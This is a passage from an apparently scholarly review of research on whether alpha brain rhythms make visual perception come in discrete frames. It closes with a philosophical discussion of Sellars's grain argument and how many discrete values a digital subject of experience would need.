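Whether someone had detected the previous disk therefore predicted their next answer much better than the phase of their alpha rhythm did. The difference of 4 percentage points may also be an overestimate, because the researchers chose where to divide the cycle after seeing which phases went with detected and missed disks.

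Busch, Dubois and VanRullen (2009), in *The Phase of Ongoing EEG Oscillations Predicts Visual Perception*, used flashes of light that each participant detected about half the time. They found an effect of phase on detection at about 7 cycles a second, slower than the alpha rhythm, and it was strongest over the front and centre of the head. Mathewson's group had found an effect further back, and their analysis could measure only multiples of 5 cycles a second, so it could not have revealed a peak at 7.

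Busch and colleagues reported that phase accounted for at least 16% of the variability in detection. This is probably not a share of the variation between single trials. If it were, and detection rose and fell smoothly over the cycle, the detection rate would have to swing between about 22% and 78%, but later researchers estimated that the difference between the best and worst phases in several earlier studies was only about 13%.

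The timing of the effect is also puzzling. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* places the effect about 200 milliseconds before the flash, but phase should matter most when the brain is processing the flash. Brüers and VanRullen (2017), in *At What Latency Does the Phase of Brain Oscillations Influence Perception?*, used simulations to show how the analysis could cause this mismatch. The filter estimates phase at each moment using recordings from before and after it, so the brain's response to the flash can distort estimates of the phase before the flash. This can make the effect seem to peak earlier than it does.

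### Failures to find the effect

Benwell, Tagliabue and colleagues (2017), in *Prestimulus EEG Power Predicts Conscious Awareness But Not Objective Visual Performance*, found no effect of phase at any frequency. They tested 14 people on 800 trials each, 200 of which had no stimulus. On the other 600, a faint spot appeared for 30 milliseconds. Participants said whether it was lighter or darker than the background and rated how clearly they had seen it. They gave higher ratings when their brain rhythms had been weaker just before the spot appeared, but their judgements of lighter or darker were no more accurate.

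Benwell and colleagues suggest that phase may not have mattered because a tone always sounded about a second before the spot, so people knew when to expect it. But the disk in the 2009 experiment also appeared at a predictable time, 400 milliseconds after a cross disappeared. Phase may instead have had a small effect that was hard to find because the researchers had to search many frequencies, times and electrodes. If they had known which ones to test, a difference of 4 percentage points in accuracy between two halves of the cycle should have been detectable, since with 14 people chance would typically change that difference by about 1 point.

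Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, list several other failures to replicate the effect, including a 2019 study by Manuela Ruzzoli's group and a 2022 study co-authored by Kyle Mathewson, who led one of the original studies. In two more studies, phase did not predict how quickly people responded.

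In many of the studies that found an effect of phase, the researchers counted only hits, so they could not separate better vision from a greater readiness to say "yes". In 2023, Tseng and colleagues included trials without a stimulus and timed their stimuli using a live estimate of phase. The hit rate changed with phase, but they found no significant change in false alarms, sensitivity (d') or the criterion for saying "yes". Pilipenko and colleagues reply that this method ignores differences between people in how long signals take to travel from the eye to the cortex, so it may have missed each person's best and worst phases.

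### Six observers with 6,020 trials each

Pilipenko and colleagues tested only six people, but each completed 6,020 trials. On each trial, a patch of visual noise appeared to the left or right of centre for 8 milliseconds. Half of the patches contained a faint vertical grating. Observers reported whether they had seen the grating and how confident they were. The researchers adjusted its contrast between blocks of trials to keep d' between 1.2 and 1.8.

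They then divided each person's alpha cycle into eight parts and calculated d' for each part. To limit the distortion from filtering, they faded out the recording between 30 and 70 milliseconds after the patch appeared.

Average d' was 1.54, and it varied by about 0.21 between the best and worst phases. The effect was statistically significant during the last 220 milliseconds before the patch appeared. Phase had no reliable effect on the criterion.

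The effect was significant in three of the six observers when each was tested individually. If phase had no effect and each person had a 5% chance of a false positive, three or more positive results would occur about 0.2% of the time. A reviewer objected that six people are too few to generalize from and that small samples tend to exaggerate effects. Pilipenko and colleagues answered that each observer counts as a separate replication. Their test is good evidence that phase affects some people's sensitivity, but it doesn't show that phase affects most people's.

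The figure of 0.21 may also be too high. Even if phase had no effect, d' would differ slightly between the eight parts of the cycle by chance, and one part would look best. With about 670 trials per observer in each part after exclusions, chance alone would typically produce an apparent swing of about 0.14. The researchers allowed for this in their significance test by comparing their results with shuffled data, but the 0.21 still includes some chance variation.

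Pilipenko and colleagues give two reasons why the effect might instead be larger than it appears. First, they adjusted the contrast to keep performance steady. This seems unlikely to have hidden much of the effect, because they changed the contrast only between blocks of 140 trials, while phase changes from moment to moment. Their second reason is more convincing. The random noise in the patches probably caused much of the variation in people's answers, leaving less for brain rhythms to explain.

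### Too small for a shutter

A swing of 0.21 around 1.54 is about 7% on either side of the mean. With the observers' average criterion, they would detect about 72% of the gratings at the best phase and 68% at the worst. In patches without a grating, they would wrongly report one about 14% of the time at the best phase and 17% at the worst. If a shutter closed completely at the worst phase, they would say "yes" about 40% of the time at that phase, whether or not a grating was there.

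An electrode on the scalp records the combined activity of many brain areas, which causes errors in measuring phase, and these errors make the effect look smaller. If the estimates were typically wrong by 60 degrees, the true swing would be about 1.7 times as large, or roughly 12% on either side of the mean. The estimates would have to be almost random to make a complete shutter look this weak.

A defender of frames could reply that each part of the visual cortex has its own shutter, opening and closing at different times, and that the electrodes would then record a mixture of their rhythms. The results can't rule this out, but it would mean that no single frame covers the whole scene. The results also can't rule out frames that take in light continuously, because a weak effect of phase on detection does not show whether a rhythm groups events in time.

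The results are more informative about the noise that limits perception. At the best phase, hits rose and false alarms fell, as they would if the observer's internal responses became less variable. Amplifying those responses should have increased both. The researchers also showed the same patches twice. Observers' two answers agreed 1 to 2 percentage points more often when both presentations came at a good phase. At a bad phase, features that did not match the grating's orientation or stripe width had more influence on what observers reported.

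The experiment may also explain why the 2009 studies found their effects over different parts of the head. Pilipenko and colleagues found effects at both the front and the back, with the best phases about half a cycle apart. A single source in the brain could produce this pattern, because its electrical field can be positive at one end of the head when it is negative at the other. Two synchronised sources could also produce it. Neither possibility explains why one study found its effect at 7 cycles a second and the other at 10.

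### The replication in many laboratories

A larger test is under way as part of #EEGManyLabs, an international project to replicate influential brain-recording experiments. *An EEGManyLabs study to test the role of the alpha phase* (Ruzzoli, Torralba Cuello and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to repeat the masked-disk experiment. The team includes researchers who have reported negative results, as well as Mathewson and Tony Ro from the original study.

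*Understanding the relationship between alpha oscillations and visual perception* (Chambers, 2023) records that reviewers accepted the plan in principle in December 2023. Because acceptance came before the results, a negative finding should be as easy to publish as a positive one. As of May 2026, the team had published the plan but no results.

Each laboratory will analyse its own data, and a meta-analysis will then combine the results. If the original finding holds up, a second experiment will make the disk's timing unpredictable. One reviewer, Luca Ronconi, warned that this would change more than people's expectations, because the disappearance of the cross can reset the phase of the rhythm, and the reset is likely to matter less if the disk appears later.

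Another reviewer, Chris Allen, pointed out that the true effect may be smaller than the one reported in 2009. A negative result could then mean either that phase has no effect or that the study was too small to find it. He therefore asked for an analysis to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. He also objected to the plan's claim that a negative result would mean there was no evidence that visual perception works in cycles, since one experiment can't settle that.

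### Phase and the timing of events

The idea that perception occurs in frames makes a more specific prediction about timing than about detection. If a brain rhythm marks the frames, its phase at the first of two flashes should determine whether they look simultaneous. *Attention and working memory* describes an older experiment by Francisco Varela and colleagues that seemed to show this. Flashes separated by a fixed interval looked simultaneous at one alpha phase and successive at the opposite phase.

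Milton and Pleydell-Pearce (2016), in *The phase of pre-stimulus alpha oscillations influences the visual perception*, also found that people were more likely to judge that two stimuli had appeared at different times at certain phases of the alpha rhythm, regardless of where they directed their attention or how strong the rhythm was. The researchers left open whether this implied frames, and a smoothly varying delay could also explain it.

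*Prestimulus Alpha Phase Modulates Visual Temporal Integration* (Johannknecht, Schnitzler and Lange, 2024) used a task in which 25 participants had to combine two pictures shown one after the other. Each picture appeared for 16 milliseconds and showed seven rings and half of another on a grid of 16 positions. Together, the pictures filled every position except one, which participants had to name. The researchers adjusted the gap between the pictures for each person, aiming for 50% correct answers. The gap averaged 60 milliseconds, and participants were right 45% of the time.

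If frames lasted 100 milliseconds, pictures that start 60 milliseconds apart would share a frame at some phases and not at others. People named the empty position correctly on 80% of trials when the second picture followed the first immediately, and guessing would give about 6%. If they could combine only pictures in the same frame, their accuracy should vary between roughly 80% and 6% over the cycle. The actual difference between the best and worst phases was about 7 percentage points.

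The effect also occurred 500 to 800 milliseconds before the first picture. A rhythm at 11 cycles a second would be more than half a cycle ahead of one at 10 by the time the pictures appeared, so even a small change in speed would make the earlier phase a poor predictor of when a frame began. The effect covered frequencies from 6 to 20 cycles a second and disappeared when the researchers looked only at 8 to 12. They concluded that combining the pictures is a rhythmic process, but they found no support for separate perceptual cycles.

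*Postdiction* reports a similarly fragile result. Alpha phase predicted whether people would experience an illusion about where stimuli were, but only in recordings from one of three types of sensor.

### The flash-lag illusion at 10 cycles a second

All these findings are correlations, so something else might affect both the rhythm and what people see. Chota and VanRullen tried to control the rhythm in a flash-lag experiment by placing a flickering ring around a clock. The clock's hand turned once a second, and its frame flashed red at one of 120 possible moments. Participants then reported where the hand had been when the flash began.

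They were testing Keith Schneider's explanation, in which the brain registers the hand's position at the end of each frame. The lag would therefore equal the time from the flash to the end of the frame, so a flash 90 milliseconds before the end would produce a lag of 90 milliseconds. If frames lasted 100 milliseconds and flashes arrived at random times within them, the lag would average 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 29 milliseconds.

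The 25 participants had an average lag of only 32 milliseconds, which on this explanation would imply frames of about 64 milliseconds. Chota and VanRullen suggest that the minute marks on the clock reduced the lag by helping people locate the hand. The standard deviation averaged 75 milliseconds, and even if frames of 100 milliseconds existed, they could account for only about 15% of this variance.

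The lag still rose and fell significantly with the ring after correction for testing several frequencies (p = 0.028). In a control experiment, rings of constant brightness produced no differences in the lag, so brightness alone probably does not explain the result. But the researchers tested only one rate of flicker. If the lag also followed a ring that flickered at 6 or 15 cycles a second, there would be less reason to attribute the effect to the alpha rhythm. Each bright phase of the ring might also have altered the perceived timing directly, which is hard to rule out because a single flash can start an alpha rhythm.

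The shape of the variation would be better evidence for frames. If perception comes in frames, the lag should shrink steadily as the flash moves later within a frame, then jump back to its maximum when the next frame begins. A smoothly varying delay would have no such jump. The published results can't show whether there is a jump, because after processing they contain only six points per cycle, averaged over people whose frames might begin at different times.

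### Attention that alternates between places

Some of the strongest claims for rhythms in perception concern attention. In 2012, Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries drew people's attention to one side of a screen with a brief flash, then waited for varying delays before testing how well they detected a faint change on either side. Detection on each side rose and fell about four times a second, and was best on one side when it was worst on the other. In 2013, Ian Fiebelkorn and colleagues found that detection at a place people were already attending to rose and fell about eight times a second.

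*Rhythmic sampling and competition of target and distractor* (Xiong, Petro and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual interpretation that attention alternates between the two places and so returns to each at half the rate. But in a study with red and blue dots in the same place, detection of changes in each colour rose and fell four times a second without alternating between the colours, which a simple switch between them would not produce.

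If detection alternates between the two sides, that is evidence against a single shutter for the whole visual field, which would make detection improve and worsen on both sides together. Alternation fits the idea that attention samples places or objects in turn, as it may when someone watches several rotating wheels.

Xiong and colleagues asked 27 people to watch for coordinated movement among flickering dots while ignoring pictures behind them. The brain's responses to the dots and to the pictures each rose and fell about once a second. People whose two responses were closer to opposite points in this cycle detected the movement better. The researchers averaged brain activity over half-second windows, each starting a quarter of a second after the last, which would have hidden any rhythm at four or eight cycles a second. Their result therefore does not conflict with the faster rhythms found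 in other studies.

The alpha rhythm may also help people ignore distractions. Redding and colleagues (2026) found that alpha phase over some parts of the head was related to performance only when there were distractors. Alpha phase also predicted how strongly the brain responded to the distractors. This suggests that a rhythm can control the influence of one part of a scene without dividing the whole scene into moments.

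### Rhythms and irregular changes

In 2022, Geoffrey Brookshire argued that the usual test for rhythms in attention can give a positive result when there is no rhythm. In this test, researchers measure detection at many delays after a cue and calculate how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. They then shuffle the delays many times and repeat the calculation. If the real data vary more at four cycles a second than nearly all the shuffled data, the researchers conclude that attention has a rhythm at that rate.

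But shuffling removes every pattern in time, including irregular ones. Someone's attention might drift unpredictably, so that performance at one delay resembles performance at the next. Suppose an experimenter measures detection every 20 milliseconds and neighbouring values correlate at 0.5, with no rhythm. The real data would have about twice as much power at four cycles a second as the shuffled data. Brookshire reanalysed published results with methods that allow for such drift and found no evidence of rhythms in how attention switches.

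Landau, Fries and colleagues replied that Brookshire had simulated the absence of a rhythm incorrectly, and so had exaggerated the rate of false positives. They argued that shuffling is a valid test of whether performance has any consistent pattern after the cue, and that a distinct peak in the spectrum can then show whether the pattern is periodic. They therefore defended shuffling as a first test, but accepted that a positive result is not enough to establish a rhythm.

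Raposo, Fiebelkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales*, tried to measure rhythms and irregular changes separately in five experiments. They measured irregular changes by their "timescale", which is how quickly the data lose their similarity to earlier moments. In 1,000 simulated recordings, the timescale was unrelated to the frequency of any rhythm they had added. A random walk, which has no rhythm, also had a measurable timescale.

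In two experiments, the same 14 people watched for a target in either two or four places. The timescale of their reaction times, a measure of how long performance stays similar from one moment to the next, averaged 0.09 seconds with two places and 0.16 seconds with four. In a third experiment, 23 other people did the two-place task while their brain activity was recorded, and those whose brain activity had shorter timescales tended to respond faster. The remaining two experiments used electrodes inside the skulls of 15 patients.

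The timescale of people's reaction times was not reliably related to the frequency of the strongest rhythm in them. But with only 14 people, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.5 to reach significance, so the two could still be moderately related. The experiments support Brookshire's point that attention varies irregularly over time in ways researchers can mistake for rhythms. Separating these irregular patterns from rhythms doesn't show that the peaks in the earlier studies were real rhythms, because that would require the peaks to be larger than irregular drift alone would produce.

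## Whether a faster brain rhythm gives finer timing

If each alpha cycle is a perceptual frame, its length should matter as well as its phase. Alpha rhythms are faster in some people than in others, and faster rhythms have shorter cycles. People with faster rhythms should therefore be able to tell two flashes apart at shorter gaps. Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024), in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*, call this the alpha temporal resolution hypothesis, which holds that the brain combines signals that arrive within one alpha cycle and separates signals that arrive in different cycles.

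Researchers usually define a person's alpha frequency as the frequency, between about 7 and 14 cycles a second, at which the rhythm is strongest. It is highly heritable and changes little between recording sessions.

### Half a cycle

By the earlier calculation for pairs of flashes, people should separate half of the pairs when the gap between flashes is half a cycle. A cycle lasts 125 milliseconds at 8 cycles a second and 77 milliseconds at 13, so this gap should be about 62 milliseconds for the slower rhythm and 38 for the faster one. Near 10 cycles a second, where most people are, one extra cycle a second should shorten it by about 5 milliseconds.

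*Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception* (Samaha and Romei, 2024) describes some early support for the idea. In two experiments from 1967, with 8 and 13 people, Kristofferson found that those with faster alpha rhythms could detect smaller gaps between a light going off and a sound stopping. In 1977, Coffin and Ganz found that the same person was more likely to see two flashes when their alpha rhythm was faster just beforehand.

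Interest revived in 2015, when Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle asked people whether they had seen one flash or two. The researchers made each single flash last as long as a pair, including the gap, so that duration couldn't give the answer away. Each person's threshold was the gap at which 75% of their answers were correct. Someone who never mistakes one flash for two can score 75% by seeing two flashes in half of the pairs, so on the frame theory this threshold should also be half a cycle.

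Adults typically need a gap of 40 to 60 milliseconds to tell two flashes in the same place from one, which is close to half an alpha cycle for most people. People with faster alpha needed shorter gaps, with a correlation of about −0.5 between alpha frequency and the gap needed. Each person was also more accurate on trials where their alpha had been faster just before the flashes. But a sliding window that was shorter in people with faster rhythms could produce the same thresholds and the same correlation.

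### Twenty-seven experiments

Samaha and Romei combined 27 experiments that compared people's alpha frequency with their performance on visual or audiovisual timing tasks. Several used the sound-induced flash illusion, in which a single flash often looks like two if two beeps accompany it. In Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, people with slower alpha experienced the illusion at longer gaps between the beeps.

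The results of all 27 experiments were in the predicted direction. The average correlation was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.53, so alpha frequency would account for about a fifth of the variation between people. Many experiments measured alpha in more than one way and reported several correlations. When Samaha and Romei pooled all 75 correlations instead of averaging them within each experiment, the estimate fell to 0.31. More than a third of the 75 came from one study with mostly negative findings.

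Researchers may have left weak results unpublished, which would make the average correlation too high. Samaha and Romei calculated that it would take 252 unpublished experiments with an average correlation of zero to make the effect negligible. This supports the existence of a link but not its estimated size, since far fewer missing results could reduce a correlation of 0.46 to 0.3.

Schoffelen and colleagues ran their own meta-analysis and were more selective about which experiments they grouped together. Samaha and Romei, in *Alpha-band Brain Dynamics and Temporal Processing*, report that this analysis gave correlations of 0.26 to 0.49, depending on the grouping, and that fewer of these were significant after a correction for publication bias. Schoffelen and colleagues also found that researchers had analysed their recordings in very different ways. A researcher who can choose between several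 electrodes, and between recordings with the eyes open or closed, has several chances to find a correlation.

### Twenty people over several days

*The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding* (Buergers and Noppeney, 2022) reported mostly negative findings. Over several days, twenty people judged whether they had seen one flash or two, with no sound, one beep or two beeps. The researchers used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from a general readiness to say "two". Neither a person's usual alpha frequency nor their alpha frequency just before the flashes affected sensitivity or that readiness.

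The comparison between people is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an experiment with 20 people has only about a 54% chance of detecting a correlation if its true value is 0.46. The comparison between trials is stronger evidence against it, because each person completed many trials.

Samaha and Romei suggest several reasons for the negative result. The flashes appeared about where the left eye has its blind spot, so some participants may have seen them with only one eye, which makes two flashes harder to separate. The single flashes were shorter than the pairs, so people with days of practice could have learned to judge duration instead. In one condition with beeps, 7 of 19 people had thresholds at the longest gap tested, 223 milliseconds, which suggests the task did not measure their limits well.

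These criticisms are reasonable, but they explain one of the two negative findings better than the other. A blind spot that affects some people more than others would obscure differences between people. But it stays in the same place from trial to trial, so it does less to explain why the same person did no better on trials with faster alpha. Samaha and Romei also point out that a few of the study's 27 correlations supported the hypothesis. But with that many correlations, one or two would probably be significant by chance.

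In response, Deodato and Melcher tested 38 people and found the expected link between alpha frequency and flash thresholds, but the link no longer held when they included people whose answers changed only gradually as the gap between flashes grew. These people may judge inconsistently, which makes their thresholds hard to estimate. Noguchi reanalysed an earlier experiment on the sound-induced illusion using the method Buergers and Noppeney recommend, and found correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between alpha frequency and sensitivity.

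The critics responded in *The Influence of Alpha Frequency on Temporal Binding across the Senses* (2024). They asked for a clearer statement of what the hypothesis covers, since researchers have applied it to many different effects. A clearer statement would make it easier to tell which negative results count against the hypothesis.

### Flicker, gratings and moving objects

If alpha frequency sets the length of a frame that all of vision shares, it should predict performance in more than one task. Haarlem, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Individual peak alpha frequency correlates with visual temporal resolution*, repeated the 2015 experiment and added a test of the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. They reproduced some of the original findings, but the link did not extend to the flicker test. According to the preprint, *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal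 resolution*, the relationship may be very small and may appear only with particular stimuli.

Three earlier studies had found that people with faster alpha could see faster flicker, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.6. The studies included both healthy people and patients with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The disorder slows alpha and makes fast flicker harder to see, so pooling the two groups could produce a correlation even if alpha frequency made no difference to what healthy people see.

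Another weakness of two-flash tasks is that people may report one flash because they missed the other, rather than because the two fused. *Alpha oscillations and aperiodic neural dynamics jointly predict visual temporal resolution, confidence*, a 2026 preprint, describes a task that largely avoids this problem. For about a second, 83 people watched two striped patches with opposite slants alternate in the same place. They saw a single plaid pattern when the alternation was fast and two separate patches when it was slow.

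People with faster alpha could separate the gratings at higher speeds, and they were more confident in their answers. The average threshold, at which people saw separate gratings half the time, was about 78 milliseconds. This supports the frame theory less than it may appear to, because if each grating stayed on for 78 milliseconds, every 100-millisecond frame would contain part of both. Frames that simply blended their contents should then have produced a plaid each time. A frame theorist would have to say that an uneven mixture can look like one grating.

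The threshold also depended on the previous answer, averaging 86 milliseconds after people had reported a plaid and 69 after they had reported separate gratings. If frame length caused this difference, cycles would have to be a quarter longer after a plaid report, as if the rhythm had slowed from 10 cycles a second to 8. More likely, recent experience changes how people interpret or judge the display.

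The researchers recorded brain activity only at rest, before the task, so they could not check whether the rhythm changed. One reviewer noted that some of the alternation rates were in the alpha range, so performance may have depended on how closely the display matched each person's own rhythm, rather than on how fast that rhythm was.

Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position*, tested whether alpha frequency was linked to the size of eight illusions in which motion changes where or how something appears. In Keith Schneider's explanation of one of them, the flash-lag illusion, the average lag is half a frame, so it should be larger in people with slower alpha. Among 61 people, alpha frequency did not correlate with the size of any of the illusions.

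Cottier and colleagues chose a sample large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, so they would probably have found a link as strong as the average in the meta-analysis, but they could have missed a weaker one. Schneider also uses frames to explain the Fröhlich effect, in which a moving object seems to appear further along its path than it does. If the same frames caused both illusions, people with a large flash lag should also have a large Fröhlich effect. An earlier study by Cottier's group found a correlation of only 0.1 between the two effects.

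### Better vision without shorter frames

Even if people with faster alpha do reliably separate closer flashes, we could learn little about frames from the correlation. The frame theory predicts that the gap people need between flashes shrinks by about 5 milliseconds for each extra cycle a second. A meta-analysis of correlations can't test that prediction, because a correlation measures how closely the results follow a line and not how steep the line is. A correlation of 0.46 could equally come from a line three times as steep, if the results were also three times as spread out.

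People with faster alpha might also just see better. Menétrey, Roinishvili, Herzog and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, using verniers, the pairs of slightly offset bars that Herzog's group also used to study postdiction. Participants said which way the lower bar was offset. The vernier appeared either alone or followed by a mask of 25 elements, which started 30 or 150 milliseconds after the vernier did.

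The analysis covered 68 healthy people and 113 people with schizophrenia, who tend to have slower alpha. Everyone included had an alpha frequency of at least 7.25 cycles a second, so nobody's cycle lasted longer than 138 milliseconds. A vernier and a mask that started 150 milliseconds apart therefore could not begin in the same cycle. If alpha frequency matters only because it determines which stimuli share a cycle, it should have made a difference at 30 milliseconds but not at 150.

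People with faster alpha did better with the early mask, with the late mask, and with no mask. The effects were small. For a healthy person with average alpha, the researchers' model implies that one extra cycle a second would raise the score from about 83% to 85% with the early mask, 94% to 95% with the late one, and 96% to 97% with none.

The results with no mask are hard to explain by fusion, because the vernier had nothing to fuse with. Less noise in the visual system would help in all three conditions. A general advantage in attention or speed might also help, since people with faster alpha also tend to do better in a variety of cognitive tasks.

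Faster alpha also goes with better detection of faint patterns. Romei and Tarasi (2026), in *Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood*, analysed results from 116 people who looked for grey circles in a checkerboard that appeared for 59 milliseconds. They compared the third of each person's trials preceded by the fastest alpha with the third preceded by the slowest. Sensitivity (d') averaged 1.65 after fast alpha and 1.46 after slow alpha, while people's readiness to report a circle did not differ reliably.

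Romei and Tarasi suggest that a brief stimulus beginning at a bad phase of the rhythm is more likely to last until a good phase if the rhythm is fast. During 59 milliseconds, a rhythm of 8 cycles a second moves through 170 degrees of its cycle, while one of 13 cycles a second moves through 276 degrees. In support of their suggestion, they found that the relation between phase and accuracy depended on the speed of the alpha rhythm.

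This explanation works only if the brain gives more weight to the best phase a stimulus covers than to the others. If it weighted them all equally, a faster rhythm would make performance more even from trial to trial but not better on average, because gains for stimuli that began at a bad phase would be offset by losses for those that began at a good one.

Slow changes in alertness could also be a simpler explanation for the effect. Alpha frequency predicted accuracy from about 1.5 seconds before the checkerboard appeared, although the prediction was stronger closer to its appearance. Over that length of time, changes in alertness could affect both the rhythm and performance.

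Even if perception has no frames, good phases could help people separate two flashes. If a flash is easier to miss at a bad phase, and a faster rhythm makes a whole flash less likely to fall within one, people with faster alpha will miss fewer flashes and more often report seeing two. Samaha and Romei accept that the two-flash task can't distinguish this from a change in how the brain groups the flashes. They also cite recordings in which alpha phase mostly changed the strength, rather than the timing, of the brain's early response to a stimulus, which favours rhythmic sampling over frames.

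### Speeding up and slowing down the rhythm

Experimenters can test whether alpha frequency causes these differences by trying to change it. One method, transcranial alternating current stimulation, passes a weak current through the scalp at a chosen frequency. Cecere and colleagues found that stimulating people below their own alpha frequency widened the range of gaps between beeps over which the sound-induced flash illusion occurred, while stimulating above it narrowed the range.

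This shows that the rhythm's speed matters more convincingly than a correlation would, because general differences in ability between people can't explain it. But the illusion does not require frames. Samaha and Romei describe a mechanism in which the first beep resets the rhythm in the visual cortex, which makes the cortex more excitable again one cycle later. A second beep that arrives then can trigger the experience of a flash. With a slower rhythm, the excitable period comes later, so the illusion can occur with a longer gap between the beeps.

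Flickering lights and pulsing sounds may also change the rhythm. *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception* (Ronconi, Busch and Melcher, 2018) used them at 2 cycles a second above or below each person's alpha frequency, then tested how well people combined or separated stimuli at many different moments afterwards. Accuracy rose and fell faster after the faster stimulation and more slowly after the slower stimulation. As with the flickering ring in the flash-lag experiment, the lights and sounds might have affected perception directly rather than by changing the rhythm.

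Some of the most direct evidence concerns the coloured line that seems to jitter inside a smoothly moving shape. In 2017, Minami and Amano found a correlation of about 0.8 between the jitter rate people saw and the frequency of their alpha rhythm. Electrical stimulation above or below a person's alpha frequency made the jitter faster or slower, respectively. The rate at which a still wheel seems to flicker also correlates with alpha frequency at about 0.8.

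These results avoid some problems with flash thresholds, because neither missing a stimulus nor having sharper vision would explain why the jitter speeds up with the rhythm. The results suggest that alpha can set the rate of a change people experience. But if the jitter comes from the brain resetting its estimates of position, alpha may only set the timing of the resets, and the line could still seem to move smoothly between them.

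## Whether granular experience would free artificial subjects from the demand for smoothness

Research on thresholds and brain rhythms has not settled whether human experience has a grain. If it does, one argument against conscious computers may fail. A digital computer stores each quantity as one of a finite number of separate values, while an even patch of red seems to have no gaps or steps. Many philosophers have found it hard to see how separate parts could produce such an experience. Roelofs, in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, quotes Grover Maxwell, who asked in 1978 how a smooth expanse of red could involve separate interactions among large numbers of electrons and ions.

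### Sellars's grain argument

In his 1962 essay *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars asked how a pink ice cube could be the same thing as a collection of colourless particles. A whole can have properties that its parts lack. For example, a ladder is made of pieces that are not ladders, and being a ladder just consists in those pieces having certain shapes and fitting together in a certain way. Sellars thought that being pink could not consist in an arrangement of colourless particles, because every region of the cube, however small, seems pink. He called this feature "ultimate homogeneity".

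His argument relies on a principle of reducibility, which holds that if an object is strictly a system of smaller objects, each of its properties must consist in the properties of those parts and the relations between them. Pink does not seem to meet this condition, so it can't belong to a system of particles. Descartes and others instead treated colour as a quality of sensation in the mind.

Sellars argued that the same problem then returns in the brain. A pink area consists of smaller pink areas, which consist of still smaller ones, and so on. A group of active nerve cells also contains smaller groups, but dividing it repeatedly soon leaves single cells, which are not groups. The cells can be divided into molecules, but that division also ends. So if the principle of reducibility applies to the brain, a sensation of pink can't be a state of a system of nerve cells.

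Sellars did not think that this problem arises for thoughts, because people conceive of a thought by its role. He compared this to following a foreign chess game by telegraph, where you know what each piece can do but not its size or shape. He also saw a helpful analogy between speech and what computers can do. On his account, a system of separate parts could think. A sensation is harder to explain because people conceive of it by its quality, as something like the pink surface that causes it.

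Sellars had two unattractive options. Either something smooth exists in addition to the nerve cells and somehow affects them, or the smoothness of colour does not exist anywhere in space and time. He hoped physics might eventually offer a third. If particles turned out to be a convenient way of dividing up a continuous reality, sensory qualities might be features of that reality that occur only with complex physical processes, such as those in the brain.

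This argument depends heavily on the principle of reducibility, which Sellars says he does not defend in the essay. Someone who rejects it can say that a group of nerve cells has a smooth quality even though nothing about the individual cells explains it.

### From brains to computers

In *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, Metzinger (2004) lists ultrasmoothness first among seven features of experience that any theory of consciousness based on representation must explain. In his account, people can attend to an exact shade and tell it from its neighbours, but they can't form a concept that would let them recognise it later.

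Together with Sellars's argument, this condition suggests a case against digital subjects:

1. Simple qualities such as pink appear ultrasmooth to anyone who experiences them.
2. A subject with such qualities must therefore represent them as ultrasmooth.
3. Only a system with endlessly many values can represent something as ultrasmooth.
4. A digital system has only finitely many separate values.
5. So no digital system can be a subject with such qualities.

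The third step is not part of Metzinger's condition, but the argument needs it, and granular human experience would count against it. If people had only finitely many colour experiences and each one still looked perfectly smooth, smoothness would not require infinitely many values. The first two steps would be unaffected, because they concern how qualities appear.

The fourth step is true of a computer's data but not of its hardware. The voltage in a transistor varies continuously, like the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and the computer treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. If smooth experience required only some continuous physical process, a computer chip would meet that requirement too.

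Sellars's own argument also applies to brains, because it covers anything made of separate parts, and nerve cells are separate parts just as transistors are. Anyone who uses it against computers therefore has to explain what exempts brains. His suggestion about a continuous reality might help, but that reality would underlie chips too, so there would have to be a further reason why sensory qualities occur only in brains.

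### How many values a machine would need

If the qualities of experience change in steps, an artificial subject would need only a finite number of values, which computers could handle easily, rather than endlessly many. The DICOM greyscale standard, which hospitals use to make medical images look consistent on different screens, gives a rough idea of the number for greys. It divides the range from 0.05 to about 4,000 candelas per square metre into 1,023 levels, each about one just-noticeable difference (JND) from the next for an average observer. Ten bits are enough to store these levels, since they can represent 1,024 values. A monitor that covers only the range from 1 to 500 candelas per square metre spans about 635 JNDs and still needs 10 bits, because 9 bits can represent only 512 values.

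The standard bases its levels on how well people see faint stripes, and it assumes that their eyes have adapted to each brightness in turn. Someone looking at a single scene would distinguish fewer greys.

Twenty bits are enough to encode the million colours that people can tell apart side by side, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, but only if the values are spaced to match the differences people can see. An ordinary screen uses 24 bits per colour, 8 each for red, green and blue, so it can show more than 16 million colours. Only 256 of these are neutral greys, because a neutral grey needs equal values of red, green and blue. If these greys were evenly spaced over 635 just-noticeable differences (JNDs), neighbours would be about 2.5 JNDs apart. This is one reason a gradual change from dark to light can show faint bands on a computer screen.

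People see these bands because they can experience shades between the ones on the screen. A subject with only 256 possible experiences of grey could not experience any shades in between. Lee's definition of a smooth spectrum requires only that no available shade is missing, so by that definition the whole change could look smooth to such a subject.

If some experiences cover a range of shades, as Lee proposes, the number of values would rise. Suppose an experience of grey could cover any unbroken range within 1,000 levels, from a single level to all of them. There would then be 500,500 possible experiences, and a computer would need 19 bits to give each its own value.

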